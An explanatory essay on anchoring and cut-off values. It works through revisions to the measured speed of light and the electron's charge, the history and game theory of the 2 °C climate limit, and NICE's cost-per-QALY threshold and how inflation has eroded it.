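Henrion and Fischhoff's one exception looks like anchoring. It was the ratio between the absolute ohm, a unit of electrical resistance, and the ohm as the US National Bureau of Standards maintained it. Experimenters knew that the ratio should be 1 if all the calibrations were right. Their results were so close to 1 that, given their stated errors, the chance of such agreement was only 1 in 200. (It is a little less impressive as the one exception among several quantities.)

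### The speed of light

Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, began recommending values for the physical constants in 1929 because laboratories were using inconsistent values. The figures below come from *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) and *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* (Bokulich and Bocchi). The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s.

| Year | Result | km/s | Stated error | Distance from modern value |
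|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 1907 | average of five results | 299,873 | – | +80.5 |
| 1907 | Rosa and Dorsey, with Birge's 1929 corrections | 299,790 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 1924 | Mercier | 299,700 | 30 | −92.5 |
| 1927 | Michelson | 299,796 | 4 | +3.5 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 |
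| 1941 | Birge's recommendation | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 |
| 1957 | International Scientific Radio Union | 299,792.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Birge's first recommendation, in 1929, was Michelson's 299,796 ± 4, a range that does include the modern value. An assessor who kept that figure would therefore have been closer to the truth in 1941 than Birge was. Birge changed his recommendation because the new evidence, which included almost 3,000 observations by Pease and Pearson, looked better. Michelson's accuracy may have been partly luck, since he had used the wrong refractive index to convert his measurement in air to a value for a vacuum.

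In 1957, Birge looked back on the eight results behind his 1941 value. They came from six investigators using four methods, and they agreed about twice as well as one would expect from their errors. According to Bokulich and Bocchi, his colleague Ernest Lawrence suggested that this happens because an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value keeps searching for faults until the result comes close to it, and then stops.

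The four measurements from 1935 to 1941 only partly support Lawrence. They lie within 5 km/s of one another, although their stated errors run from 6 to 15 km/s. If those errors are standard deviations, a chi-squared test puts the chance of such close agreement at about 1%. But the table lists Anderson's first result and Hüttel's result as later corrected for the speed of light pulses in air. They originally published 299,764 and 299,768 km/s. With those figures the chance is about 11%, which is unremarkable. So these experimenters had not stopped especially close to the accepted value, and a legitimate correction produced much of the suspicious agreement.

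Birge is a better candidate for anchoring. He suggested 299,776 ± 4 in 1934 and arrived at the same figure in 1941, after choosing which results to use, correcting some of them and reassessing their errors. For the Pease and Pearson data, he got an error of 6 by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. The spread of all their data is 13.3, and using that as the error would put the modern value less than one and a half errors from their result.

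Isaac writes that the post-war values were four standard deviations from Birge's. But Birge worked with probable errors, which are about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the distance was about 2.8 standard deviations. A miss that large should happen about once in 200 times, rather than less than once in 20,000.

During the Second World War, engineers on Oboe, a British radar system that guided bombers by timing radio signals, found that the official speed of light gave systematically wrong distances. After the war, Carl Aslakson had the same problem when he compared distances from Shoran, an American system, with ground surveys. He checked the equipment and calculations and, as a last resort, solved for the speed itself. Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the Army Map Service implied almost the same speed, 299,792.3 km/s.

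Essen's and Bergstrand's laboratory results also pointed to a higher value, but the older, lower measurements were not discarded at once. A 1951 survey recommended a figure between the two groups, a poor compromise because at least one group evidently had an error that nobody had accounted for. The next major review dropped all measurements made before Aslakson's. Even in 1955, Scientific American's *The Speed of Light* raised the possibility that the speed had changed in the previous 20 years.

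### The electron's charge and Feynman's account

Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by timing oil drops as they fell under gravity and rose in an electric field. His calculation needed the viscosity of air, η, because air resistance slows the drops. Roughly,

$$e\propto\eta^{3/2}$$

so a viscosity that is 0.4% too low makes the charge 0.6% too low. Timing more drops cannot reveal the mistake, because every drop has the same error. Millikan (1910) had written that only the measurement of viscosity limited the accuracy of his method. Millikan (1913), in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, added that any appreciable error had to lie in the constants of the formula, since the readings agreed so well.

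He was right about that, and the viscosity value was wrong. Henrion and Fischhoff put the resulting miss at 0.6%, or three standard deviations. But NIST, the US standards institute, gives a much smaller stated error for his final value of 1917, and the miss was about fourteen times that error. Presumably Henrion and Fischhoff used an earlier, more cautious error estimate.

Richard Feynman made the measurements that followed Millikan's famous in a 1974 lecture. In his account, each new value was a little higher than the last, until they settled at the correct one. He said physicists looked harder for errors in results far above Millikan's than in results closer to his.

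The published values below allow a rough test. They come from SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), NIST and *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), and are in units of 10⁻²¹ coulombs. The modern value of the electron charge is 160.218.

| Year | Result | Method | Value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | oil drop | 159.24 | 0.07 |
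| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 159.24 | – |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 159.88 | – |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 160.31 | – |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 160.23 | 0.02 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-ray | 160.3 | 0.1 |
| 1936 | Kellström | oil drop | 160.71 | 0.37 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | oil drop | 158.5 | 0.27 |
| 1937 | Birge | review | 160.21 | 0.02 |

Wadlund's value matches Millikan's to the last digit, and the next two are higher, as Feynman said. But the climb took only three years and overshot the modern value. The later X-ray results are all close to the modern value, while of the two oil-drop results of 1936, one is too high and the other too low. It is more accurate to say that nobody suspected the error for about fifteen years, and that the value then changed quickly once physicists had a different method. Feynman's explanation could still be right for 1928 and 1929, since published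 values don't show how hard anyone looked for mistakes.

The X-ray method gave the electron's charge without relying on a value for viscosity. Physicists measured X-ray wavelengths with a finely ruled grating and used them to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal. They calculated Avogadro's number from that spacing and the crystal's density, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by that number to get the charge of one electron.

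DuMond recalls in *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants* that Millikan held "tenaciously" to his value, arguing that X-rays sampled only the surface of the crystal, where the spacing might differ. The objection was reasonable and testable, and DuMond, a former graduate student of Millikan's, ran experiments that ruled it out. In 1936 Millikan called him in to say that the reasoning was incontrovertible and the value would have to change.

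### Unequal checking and discarded data

The clearest case of an expected number changing results is the electron's g-factor, which describes its magnetism and is about 2. Einstein and de Haas expected 1 and measured 1.02 ± 0.10 in 1915. Samuel Barnett, working independently, had found 2.0 and 2.3. Jeng reports that Barnett repeated his experiments after hearing of their result and got values between 1.1 and 1.4. Barnett's measurements can therefore be compared before and after he learned of the other result, which is not possible for the speed of light or the electron's charge.

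Unequal checking can also leave mistakes in the calculations. When Nichols and Hull first measured the pressure of light, their result agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later physicists found several mistakes in their arithmetic, and correcting them increased the disagreement to 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if the mistakes had spoiled the agreement.

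Discarding data can also make a stated error too small. Millikan wrote that he had reported every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebook shows that he left some out, a few of them only because their charge was too far from what he expected. This could have narrowed his stated error, but his value was low because of the figure he used for the viscosity of air. *Generalized Universal Inference* re-analyses his published data with a more cautious statistical method, whose 68% range just about reaches the modern value. The paper suggests that such a range might have led physicists to the correct value sooner. Perhaps, but a wider range would not have revealed that the viscosity figure was wrong.

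### Blind analysis

Blind analysis hides the result from experimenters so that they can't stop making corrections once it matches the value they expected. Someone adds a secret offset to the data, and the experimenters learn the offset and subtract it only after they have made all their corrections and finalized their method.

William Fairbank's group used blind analysis to recheck its apparent discovery of free quarks, particles with a third of the electron's charge. The group had measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on small niobium spheres, in units of the electron's charge. The blind analysis gave +0.189 and +0.253, which fit neither quark theory nor any other major theory. The change was large, but one case is little evidence of how much blinding alters a typical result.

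For the measurement of the muon's magnetism that Fermilab published in 2021, someone outside the experiment secretly shifted the rate of its clock, and six analysis groups each worked with a further offset of their own. The groups compared results and decided to publish before anyone revealed the clock's true rate, so nobody could have moved the result towards or away from the theoretical prediction by choosing when to stop the analysis. The result differed from the prediction of the time by 4.2 standard deviations.

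Blinding would not have saved Millikan, however. He would have put the same wrong viscosity into the formula and uncovered the same wrong charge.

### Quantities that nobody can measure yet

The accepted values of both constants changed when someone determined them by a method that did not share the old error. A forecast of when something will happen usually cannot be checked by an independent method until the date arrives. Eight measurements by four methods agreed on a wrong speed of light, so agreement among forecasters who have read one another's work should count for less. The 1950 and 1957 values, however, agreed because both were almost exactly right.

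When there is no later value to check against, estimates can be compared with their average, but this assumes that the average is correct. *Hubble tensions* (2022) makes this comparison for 163 measurements of how fast the universe is expanding, and finds that even some from after 2000 lie too far from the average for their stated errors. In 1941, the same method would have made Michelson's good 1927 value for the speed of light an outlier, because it differed from Birge's figure by five times the stated error.

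Past errors can show how much to widen a range. Shlyakhter's formula for past errors in physics implies that a 95% range should extend about 3.8 stated standard deviations each way, instead of the usual 1.96. He found that United Nations population projections and American energy projections did worse, and for those the same formula gives about eight. That assumes the forecasters meant their low and high figures to contain the truth 68% of the time. If they meant a higher probability, they were even more overconfident. Widening a range doesn't show whether its central estimate is too high or too low.

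*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) describes a long dispute among the people who recommend values for the constants over whether to give wider ranges for safety or narrower ones for precision. CODATA, the committee that now recommends the values, prefers narrow ranges because they expose disagreements between measurements, which help physicists find mistakes. This policy makes sense when laboratories keep measuring and the committee revises its values every four years, so everyone can adopt the new values together. For a quantity that nobody can check for decades, a range that is too narrow may mislead its users.

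In *Uncertainty*, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) use the history of the speed of light to argue that inquiry into uncertainty doesn't have to end in a number. Millikan's stated error was far too small, but in 1910 he had named the input that needed correcting.

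## The 2 °C limit: a cut-off that governments could agree on

Governments have agreed to keep global warming below 2 °C, measured from the pre-industrial level. This limit is a choice about how much warming to accept, so no experiment could correct it the way X-ray measurements corrected Millikan's value for the electron's charge. Scientists can estimate how much damage 2 °C would do, but how much damage is too much depends on people's values. Even so, the Copenhagen Accord, which world leaders drew up in 2009, called the need to stay below 2 °C "the scientific view".

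### From a rough guess to a treaty

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2 °C figure to papers that the economist William Nordhaus wrote in 1975 and 1977. Nordhaus suggested, as a first approximation, that warming from carbon dioxide should stay within the normal range of long-term climatic variation. He put that range at about ±5 °C and thought the present climate was near its warm end, so another 2 or 3 °C would make the planet warmer than at any time in the last several hundred thousand years. He called this way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory".

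Later users of the number dropped some details. Nordhaus measured from the temperature of the 1970s, which was already a few tenths of a degree above the pre-industrial level. He wrote "2 or 3", but later users kept only the 2. In his model he limited carbon dioxide rather than temperature, setting the limit at a doubling and also trying increases of 50% and 200%. In 2010 he told Carlo Jaeger that he had forgotten making the suggestion.

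The number played little part in policy until 1990, when an international advisory group on greenhouse gases proposed it for a different reason. The group's report, *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), set 2 °C as an upper limit beyond which "the risks of grave damage to ecosystems" would increase rapidly. The report also warned that warming above 1 °C might set off unpredictable responses and extensive damage, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), but politicians took up the higher figure. Participants at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam had agreed on the targets and advised governments to review and adjust them periodically because the science was uncertain.

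In 1992 the UN climate convention committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, without defining the word. Three years later the German Advisory Council on Global Change published a derivation that anyone can repeat. The Council took the highest average temperature of roughly the last 800,000 years, 16.1 °C, and added a margin of 0.5 °C. It then subtracted the current temperature, 15.3 °C, which left room for another 1.3 °C. Adding the 0.7 °C of warming that had already happened gives the limit:

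$$(16.1+0.5)-15.3+0.7=2.0$$

The 2 °C result depends on the margin of 0.5 °C. With no margin the same sum gives 1.5 °C, and with a margin of 1 °C it gives 2.5 °C. The German Advisory Council on Global Change may have chosen the margin to reach 2 °C, since that figure was already in circulation, though half a degree is also a natural margin to pick. In *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995), the Council acknowledged that its analysis had the character of a thought experiment.

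Jaeger and Jaeger think the Council mattered mainly because it convinced Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. According to Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, Merkel and her European colleagues met in Luxembourg on 25 June 1996 and agreed a position for the next UN climate conference. They concluded that global temperatures should not rise more than 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. They referred to the serious risk of such an increase and particularly to the very high rate of change, although a limit on total warming doesn't restrict how fast it happens.

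In 2005 an EU policy paper added the economic argument that the benefits of the limit outweighed its costs. Jaeger and Jaeger checked this against the paper's own figures. Lowering the limit from 2.5 to 2 °C would avoid damage worth about 0.5% of world output in 2100, at a cost of about 0.07%. With a gap that large, it would be worth lowering the limit further, to 1 °C or even 0.5 °C. The figures supported strong climate policy, but not a limit of 2 °C in particular.

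American diplomats removed the 2 °C limit from a draft G8 statement in 2008, according to Carbon Brief. A year later the United States and the other G8 countries endorsed it, and so did the Copenhagen Accord. Governments formally adopted it at the UN conference in Cancún in 2010.

Over thirty-five years, the argument for the limit changed from the range of past climates to rapidly rising risks, and then to costs and benefits, while the number stayed at 2 °C. If the limit were an estimate, that would be a strong sign of anchoring. It matters less for a cut-off, because people can agree on a rule for different reasons. Lahn describes the limit as another boundary object, which the EU adopted believing it came from science, but which most of the scientific literature treats as political.

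### What the science supports

Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, argue that no scientific assessment ever justified 2 °C as a safe level of warming. They accept global temperature as the quantity to limit. Scientists have measured it for more than a century, and it rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. But they found little evidence of a single global threshold, at 2 °C or any other temperature.

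Damage can rise steeply without any such threshold. Knutti and colleagues report that very hot days become about six times as common in a world 1 °C warmer, and more than twenty times as common in one 2 °C warmer. These figures are good evidence that 2 °C is much worse than 1 °C, but they don't help anyone choose between 1.8 and 2.2 °C, because the risk rises smoothly between them.

Specific dangers don't single out 2 °C either. Jaeger and Jaeger considered the possible breakdown of the ocean circulation that warms the North Atlantic. Simulations suggested that the circulation would continue with up to 2.5 °C of warming, and the economic damage from a breakdown looked surprisingly small, which would support a higher limit. Sea-level rise is a reason for a lower limit, because in past climates sea level changed by about 20 metres for each degree, though over centuries or millennia. Other examples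 of dangerous change have suggested limits from 1 to 4 °C.

Economic calculations disagree just as widely. By 2008 Nordhaus had calculated an optimal path on which warming reached about 3.5 °C around 2200. Jaeger and Jaeger drew cost and benefit curves consistent with Nicholas Stern's review for the British government, and on those curves about 2 °C looked reasonable. The two results differ because of disputed assumptions, such as how much weight to give future generations and what returning to pre-industrial temperatures would cost.

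The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states that science can only partly support a definition of "dangerous", because defining it involves value judgements. Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, traces the 2 °C limit to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s. Evidence can show that 5 °C would be reckless, but it leaves a wide range of defensible limits, including 2 °C.

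### A round number to meet at

Jaeger and Jaeger accept most of this and defend the limit anyway, as a focal point. Many European cities have a speed limit of 50 km/h. Nobody can prove that 50 is better than 47 or 53, but a city needs one limit, and 50 is the obvious number. Likewise, they argue, 2 °C is simple, people understand it as a strong call for action, and in 2010 no other climate target was nearly as prominent. They concede that 3 °C might have worked as well. (Its roundness also depends on the scale: to an American, the limit is 3.6 °F.)

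The comparison with a speed limit has a weakness, which Jaeger and Jaeger partly acknowledge. A speed limit applies to each driver, and the police can fine anyone who breaks it. The 2 °C limit applies to all countries' combined emissions, so no country can keep or break it alone. Governments can therefore all support the limit without agreeing on who should cut emissions.

That may even be why they agreed on it. According to *2°C* (2011), a working paper from the French policy institute IDDRI, the limit was the only formulation that the parties could accept, and also the vaguest and least directly binding. In 2014, the political scientist David Victor told National Geographic that the target was increasingly "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance". He thought that keeping it forced people to pretend it was feasible.

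### Collective action with a danger line

Whether an agreed limit can change what countries do depends on their incentives. Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions by up to 10 units, at a cost of 1 per unit. If their cuts total less than a certain threshold, a disaster costs every country 20.

If everyone knows that the line is at 50, an equal share is 5 units each. As long as the others cut their share, a country that cuts only 4 saves 1 and loses 20, so it has no reason to fall short. If the others do nothing, cutting is pointless, because one country can't reach 50 alone. This is a coordination game, in which each country mainly needs confidence that the others will do their part.

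If the line is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, its average position is still 50, but each unit cut lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The country making the cut gains 0.2 from this and gives up 1, so every country does best by cutting nothing, whatever the others do. Yet each unit cut is worth 0.2 to each of the ten countries, or 2 in total, so all of them would be better off if everyone cut the full 10. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

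More generally, let *L* be each country's loss, *c* the cost of a unit, *N* the number of countries and *w* the width of the range in which the line may lie. A further cut within that range is worthwhile

$$\text{for one country if }\frac{L}{w}>c,\qquad\text{for the whole group if }\frac{NL}{w}>c$$

In this example, cooperating is in a country's own interest only if the range is narrower than 20 units, though the group as a whole would gain from cutting even if the range were much wider.

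| Possible positions of the line | Value of one unit to the country that cuts it | Value to all ten | Largest cut per country that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| 41 to 59 | 1.11 | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| 39 to 61 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 |

Widening the range of possible thresholds slightly, from 41–59 to 39–61, makes cooperation collapse. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster harms cooperation much less. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 30 but the threshold is known to be 50, falling short by one unit still saves 1 but means losing at least 10.

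### What happened in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this theory by having people play such games. When players knew where the danger line was, groups were virtually certain to cooperate and avoid crossing it, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the line was.

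The players also made proposals and pledges before contributing. When the line was known, groups pledged and contributed close to what they had proposed. When it was uncertain, they pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg then tested whether behaviour changes sharply at a dividing line between small and large uncertainty, like the width of 20 in the example, and found that it did. This is discouraging for climate science, because research that narrows the uncertainty may not improve cooperation until the uncertainty falls below that line.

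*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar experiment in which every group succeeded when the threshold was known. Uncertainty generally reduced success, most of all when players didn't know how probable the different positions were. Not knowing the probabilities is closer to the real situation than a neat range of 0 to 100. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

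An uncertain danger line may still be better than none. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2013), players gave more when they faced an uncertain line than when damage rose only gradually. So talking about "dangerous" climate change may have helped somewhat, even though nobody knew where the danger began.

### Why a wrong line can help, and why 2 °C may not

In the example, a false belief can be better for everyone than an accurate one. Suppose the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, but all ten countries believe it is at exactly 50. Each cuts 5, and they avoid disaster about half the time. Each country loses about 15 on average, 5 from the cuts and about 10 from disasters. If they had understood the uncertainty, they would have cut nothing and lost 20. They would have done better still if each had cut the full 10, because each would then have lost only 10.

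A wrong line can also do harm. If the true line is at 60, countries that stop at 50 pay 5 for their cuts and still lose 20, which is worse than doing nothing. Real cuts would still do some good, because less warming means less damage whether or not there is a threshold. But people who mistake a limit for a safe level may stop cutting too early.

All of this requires countries to believe that something terrible happens at the line. Players in the laboratory could believe it because the experimenter told them where the line was and took their money if they fell short. Governments can't discover where nature's danger lines are by agreeing on a number. If they regard 2 °C as a political compromise, they are in the same position as the players who didn't know exactly where the line was, however precise the number in the treaty is.

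Players with equal resources can also find fair shares more easily than countries that differ enormously in wealth and past emissions. The players who paid for the cuts would themselves suffer the loss, whereas many people who will suffer from warming are not yet born.

The negotiations went more like the games in which the line was uncertain. Governments agreed on 2 °C and then pledged much smaller cuts than it required. Knutti and colleagues quote a UN conference that noted this "significant gap" with "grave concern", and they judged in 2015 that the limit had failed to trigger the necessary reductions. At that time, the world was on a path that could lead to 3 to 5 °C of warming by 2100. By 2023, the UN Environment Programme was projecting 2.6 °C under current policies. The limit may have contributed to that improvement, but so did cheaper renewable energy, and nobody can rerun the period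 without the limit to find out how much each mattered.

The limit had one useful consequence that hardly depends on its exact value. Warming roughly follows total carbon dioxide emissions, so any temperature limit implies a fixed carbon dioxide budget, and emissions must eventually fall to about zero. This holds for 1.5, 2 or 3 °C, although the deadlines differ. Zero is also a better focal point for individual countries than a temperature limit, because each country can check its own emissions against it.

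### How governments added 1.5 °C

The Cancún agreement of 2010 already included a promise to consider a stricter limit of 1.5 °C. Some developing countries and activists had argued that 2 °C was unsafe, but Lahn points out that they accepted the idea of a global temperature limit and asked for a lower one.

Between 2013 and 2015 the UN held a formal review in which experts answered delegates' questions. According to *Framing and Context*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C, the review found that some regions and vulnerable ecosystems faced high risks even above 1.5 °C of warming. It also rejected the idea that warming of up to 2 °C was safe, and recommended treating 2 °C as a "defence line". By then more than a hundred countries supported a limit of 1.5 °C.

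In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. Adding 1.5 °C was easier than replacing 2 °C, since countries that had built their policies around 2 °C could keep those policies. Having two numbers also left room for disagreement about which was the real limit.

Jaeger and Jaeger had written that 2 °C was a much better focal point than 1.5 °C, and that several decades of experience might justify a change. The change came after five years, with support from some of the scientists behind the original limit. Schellnhuber, whose reasoning the German Council had used in 1995, defended the new wording in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann, 2016). New evidence about risks and pressure from the countries that expected to suffer most both helped to change the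 number.

### When the world passes a limit

Eight years after the Paris Agreement, the Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent international panel, put warming at about 1.2 °C. In 2024 the world had its first calendar year more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. The Paris limit refers to long-term averages that exclude natural variation, so that year alone did not breach it. If scientists use a twenty-year average centred on the year in question, they can confirm a breach from measurements only about ten years after it happens. The starting point is also unclear, because "pre-industrial" can mean 1750, before anyone measured global temperature, or the later nineteenth century.

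In the game with a known threshold, crossing it would remove the reason to cooperate, because further cuts could no longer prevent the disaster. In the real climate, there is little sign of a global threshold at exactly 1.5 °C, and every further tenth of a degree adds to the damage. A government that believed in such a threshold might wrongly conclude, after warming passed 1.5 °C, that it was too late to act.

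Jaeger and Jaeger argued in advance that exceeding the limit would not be an argument against it, just as speeding is not an argument against speed limits. They wanted to stabilise warming at no more than 2 °C in the long run and were willing to accept a temporary overshoot. A speeding driver can brake, but to bring temperatures down substantially, countries would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a scale that nobody has yet attempted, and some losses, such as extinctions, would be permanent. If an overshoot can last for decades, almost any level of emissions this year is compatible with the limit, provided that someone promises to remove enough carbon dioxide later.

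The lower limit still has some legal force. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5 °C as the primary temperature goal that the parties to the Paris Agreement had accepted. Courts can keep judging governments' plans against a number even when few people expect the world to meet it.

Passing 1.5 °C should also affect immediate policy less than the limit's prominence suggests. Knutti and colleagues argued that governments at the time faced very similar decisions whether they aimed for 1.5 or 2 °C. A government that gives up on 1.5 °C therefore has little reason to slow its emissions cuts over the next few years, unless it also gives up on 2 °C.

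## The price of a year of healthy life: cut-offs in health spending

Cut-offs in health spending affect decisions directly, unlike the 2 °C limit, which a government could endorse without changing its own policies. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares what a new medicine costs for each extra year of healthy life with a cut-off. If the medicine costs much more, the National Health Service (NHS) usually doesn't buy it. NICE formally adopted a cut-off of £20,000 to £30,000 in 2004 and kept it until March 2026, when ministers raised both figures by £5,000 under a trade agreement with the United States.

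### A drug on either side of the line

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in perfect health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY. Researchers get the fractions by asking thousands of members of the public how good or bad different states of health would be (NICE, 2025).

Suppose patients on the existing treatment live for 3 years at a quality of 0.6, and patients on a new drug live for 4 years at 0.65. The gain is

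$$(4\times 0.65)-(3\times 0.6)=0.8\ \text{QALYs}$$

The cost-per-QALY ratio is the drug's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs. If the drug adds £23,600 to the cost of treating each patient, the ratio is £29,500, just under the old upper limit. If the company charges £800 more, the ratio is £30,500 and the drug is over the line. A tiny change in the quality score can do the same. At the original price, a score of 0.64 instead of 0.65 reduces the gain to 0.76 QALYs and raises the ratio to about £31,100. (Real appraisals also give less weight to costs and benefits that come later.)

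In practice, committees apply the cut-off somewhat flexibly. Under the old range, a committee normally accepted a drug that cost less than £20,000 per year of healthy life. Between £20,000 and £30,000 it looked harder, for instance at how certain the evidence was, and above £30,000 it needed special reasons to accept the drug.

### From past decisions to a rule

NICE began work in 1999 without an explicit cut-off. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), the range NICE adopted five years later reflected patterns in its committees' past decisions and was "a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access". The committees' past practice so became a rule for their later decisions. This rule at least treated patients with different diseases similarly, but past decisions don't show whether the NHS could have bought more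 health with the same money.

It was also unclear who should reconsider the number, since NICE and the government could each reasonably regard it as the other's responsibility. NICE publicly explained why the range had never changed, writing that governments should decide the level of health spending and that no government since 1999 had chosen to change the cut-off. Yet until March 2026 only NICE's board could change it, and the health secretary had no legal power to direct the board to do so.

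Meanwhile, the prices that the NHS would accept changed more than the standard range did, because NICE added exceptions. NICE can use methods that allow prices about 10% higher on average for potentially curative treatments, and a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases.

### The American $50,000

American researchers have long used a rounder figure, $50,000 per QALY. *Updating Cost-Effectiveness* (2014), by Neumann, Cohen and Weinstein, describes the usual story of the figure's origin. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to people with kidney failure. Dialysis supposedly cost about $50,000 per QALY, so Congress had implicitly accepted that price.

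Neumann and his co-authors doubted this, partly because researchers did not use the figure widely until the mid-1990s, more than twenty years after the decision. Scott Grosse, in his 2008 history of the figure, dates it to 1992 and suggests that it appealed mainly as a convenient round number. The dialysis story would be a poor justification even if it were true. Paying $50,000 for a QALY would show that Congress thought one was worth *at least* that much, which is no reason to reject a treatment that costs $60,000 per QALY.

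American consumer prices rose by about 55% between 1995 and 2014, so the $50,000 cut-off would have had to rise to about $78,000 to keep pace with inflation. Neumann, Cohen and Weinstein preferred researchers to use several cut-offs, and suggested $100,000 or $150,000 for anyone who needed a single one. The $50,000 figure looks more like an anchor than NICE's range does, because it had few of the advantages of a shared rule. No national body had to apply it to each new drug, and researchers could have switched to a better number without waiting for anyone else.

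### What the health service gives up

If the NHS budget is fixed, money for a new drug has to come from other care. A drug then improves health overall only if it produces a QALY more cheaply than the care it displaces. In principle, NICE could therefore derive its cut-off from evidence by measuring how much health the NHS loses when it has a little less to spend.

In *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (2015), Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated how health spending affected deaths in England. They used local purchasing bodies' 2008 spending by disease area and deaths from 2008 to 2010. They first estimated how a purchaser with a larger budget divided the extra money among disease areas, and then how much extra spending in an area reduced deaths. Places with more illness get more money, which can make spending look useless in a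 simple comparison. The researchers therefore used only the variation in spending that they could predict from factors they assumed had no separate effect on deaths.

Finally, they converted the deaths into QALYs. The data did not record how spending affected patients' quality of life, so they assumed that spending reduced the burden of illness in line with its effect on deaths, and extended this assumption to areas of care where few people die. The result was £12,936 per QALY. They estimated an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000 and a 97% probability that it was below £30,000.

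On this estimate, the drug in the example harms health overall even when it passes NICE's test at £29,500 per QALY:

$$0.8-\frac{23{,}600}{12{,}936}\approx -1.0\ \text{QALYs}$$

Each patient gains 0.8 QALYs, while other patients, whom nobody can identify, lose about 1.8.

The conversion from deaths to QALYs is probably the weakest step, because much of what the NHS does relieves illness without preventing death. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026), a commentary on later work by Claxton, objects that such estimates describe the average effect of displaced spending, whereas an NHS with years of warning might cut its least useful services first. That is possible, but Claxton and colleagues found that changes in spending had larger effects on health where purchasers were under more financial pressure. They thought their estimate was, if anything, too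 high.

Later estimates from the same research group range from about £6,000 to £13,000 per QALY. The health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its impact assessments. It therefore assumes that £30,000 spent elsewhere in the NHS would produce two QALYs, while NICE could recommend spending the same amount on a drug that produced one. One retrospective analysis found that the new medicines NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 generated 3.75 million QALYs, while the same money would have generated about 5 million elsewhere in the NHS. That comparison depends heavily on the same kind of estimate, so it isn't independent confirmation.

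### What inflation did to the range

An amount of cash that nobody adjusts shrinks every year, as dollar cut-offs in AI laws also will. Depending on the index, British inflation averaged roughly 2.5 to 3% a year between 2004 and 2026. At 2.5%, the top of NICE's range lost about 42% of its value:

$$\frac{30{,}000}{1.025^{22}}\approx 17{,}400$$

| Range | In 2004 prices, at 2.5% inflation | In 2004 prices, at 3% inflation |
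|---|---|---|
| £20,000 to £30,000 in 2004 | £20,000 to £30,000 | £20,000 to £30,000 |
| £20,000 to £30,000 in 2026 | £11,600 to £17,400 | £10,400 to £15,700 |
| £25,000 to £35,000 in 2026 | £14,500 to £20,300 | £13,000 to £18,300 |

At the lower rate, the range would have had to rise to about £34,400 to £51,600 to regain its original value. The £5,000 increase makes up for only six to nine of the twenty-two years of inflation.

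The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, said the cut-off needed to double, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Is the government's pricing dispute with industry affecting medicines access for patients?* ABPI's *We're not doing everything we can* converted £30,000 to 2024 prices by counting inflation from 1999, when NICE had no official cut-off. Counting from 1999 instead of 2004 makes the result about 13% higher if inflation is 2.5% a year.

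The inflation argument supports a higher cut-off, while the York estimate supports a lower one. Adjusting for inflation makes sense if £20,000 to £30,000 was right in 2004, but the committees' past decisions gave little reason to think so.

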